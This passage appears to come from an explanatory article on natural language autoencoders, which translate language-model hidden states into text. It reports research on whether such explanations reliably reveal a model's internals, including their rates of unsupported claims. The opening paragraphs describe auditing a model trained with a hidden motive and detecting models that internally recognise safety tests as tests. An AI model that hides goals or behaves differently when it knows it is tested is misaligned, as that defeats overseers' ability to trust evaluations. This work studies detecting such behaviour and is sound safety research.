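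Another test used a model trained to have a hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with these explanations identified the motive in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data. With other tools it succeeded in less than 3%.

Anthropic also uses the method to look for signs that a model represents a safety test as a test. In one coding test, explanations contained such signs in 16% of cases, although the model's text contained none. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as one would expect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that such manipulations show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. The manipulations don't show that this state has the detailed content that the explanations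 attribute to it.

### Plausible content that the text does not support

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked explanations from the four systems that Anthropic released. The second column shows how often another language model, given only the explanation, correctly answered questions about properties of the source text, such as its topic. The third shows the share of the explanation's claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

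| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The last column may overstate the problem, because a correct claim about what the model was about to write would also count as unsupported. But many claims were clearly false. For example, one source text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two resemble the real surname, and such near misses may help the reconstructor.

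Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed about equally common during training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also showed that an explanation can be informative without improving the reward. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two average to zero, so it doesn't lower the best expected error. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor remove noise from the hidden state using the explanation, so that ruling out possibilities can earn a reward. It kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

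Different explanations can also reconstruct a hidden state about equally well, just as different images can share a code. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which different initialisations led to similar reconstruction accuracy but explanations of differing plausibility. An implausible explanation isn't necessarily wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling a claim about dogs "false" when the text is a baking recipe, because the claim might describe the computation, however unlikely that is.

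Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several positions were more often true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims directly for the last 50 rounds of training. This made checkable claims about the text more accurate, but when they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. This reward also can't be used for claims about the model's internal processing, because there is no text to check them against.

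Bazzani and Mossing found some evidence that explanations can add to what the target model reports. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period from explanations of its hidden states than from the text itself. But the verbaliser is a retrained copy of Qwen3-8B, so it may have recovered part of the text and inferred the answer from that.

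Better reconstruction did not always make the explanations more useful. Scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less informative about a book's period and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these details contribute little to rebuilding the hidden state, so the verbaliser replaces them with details that contribute more.
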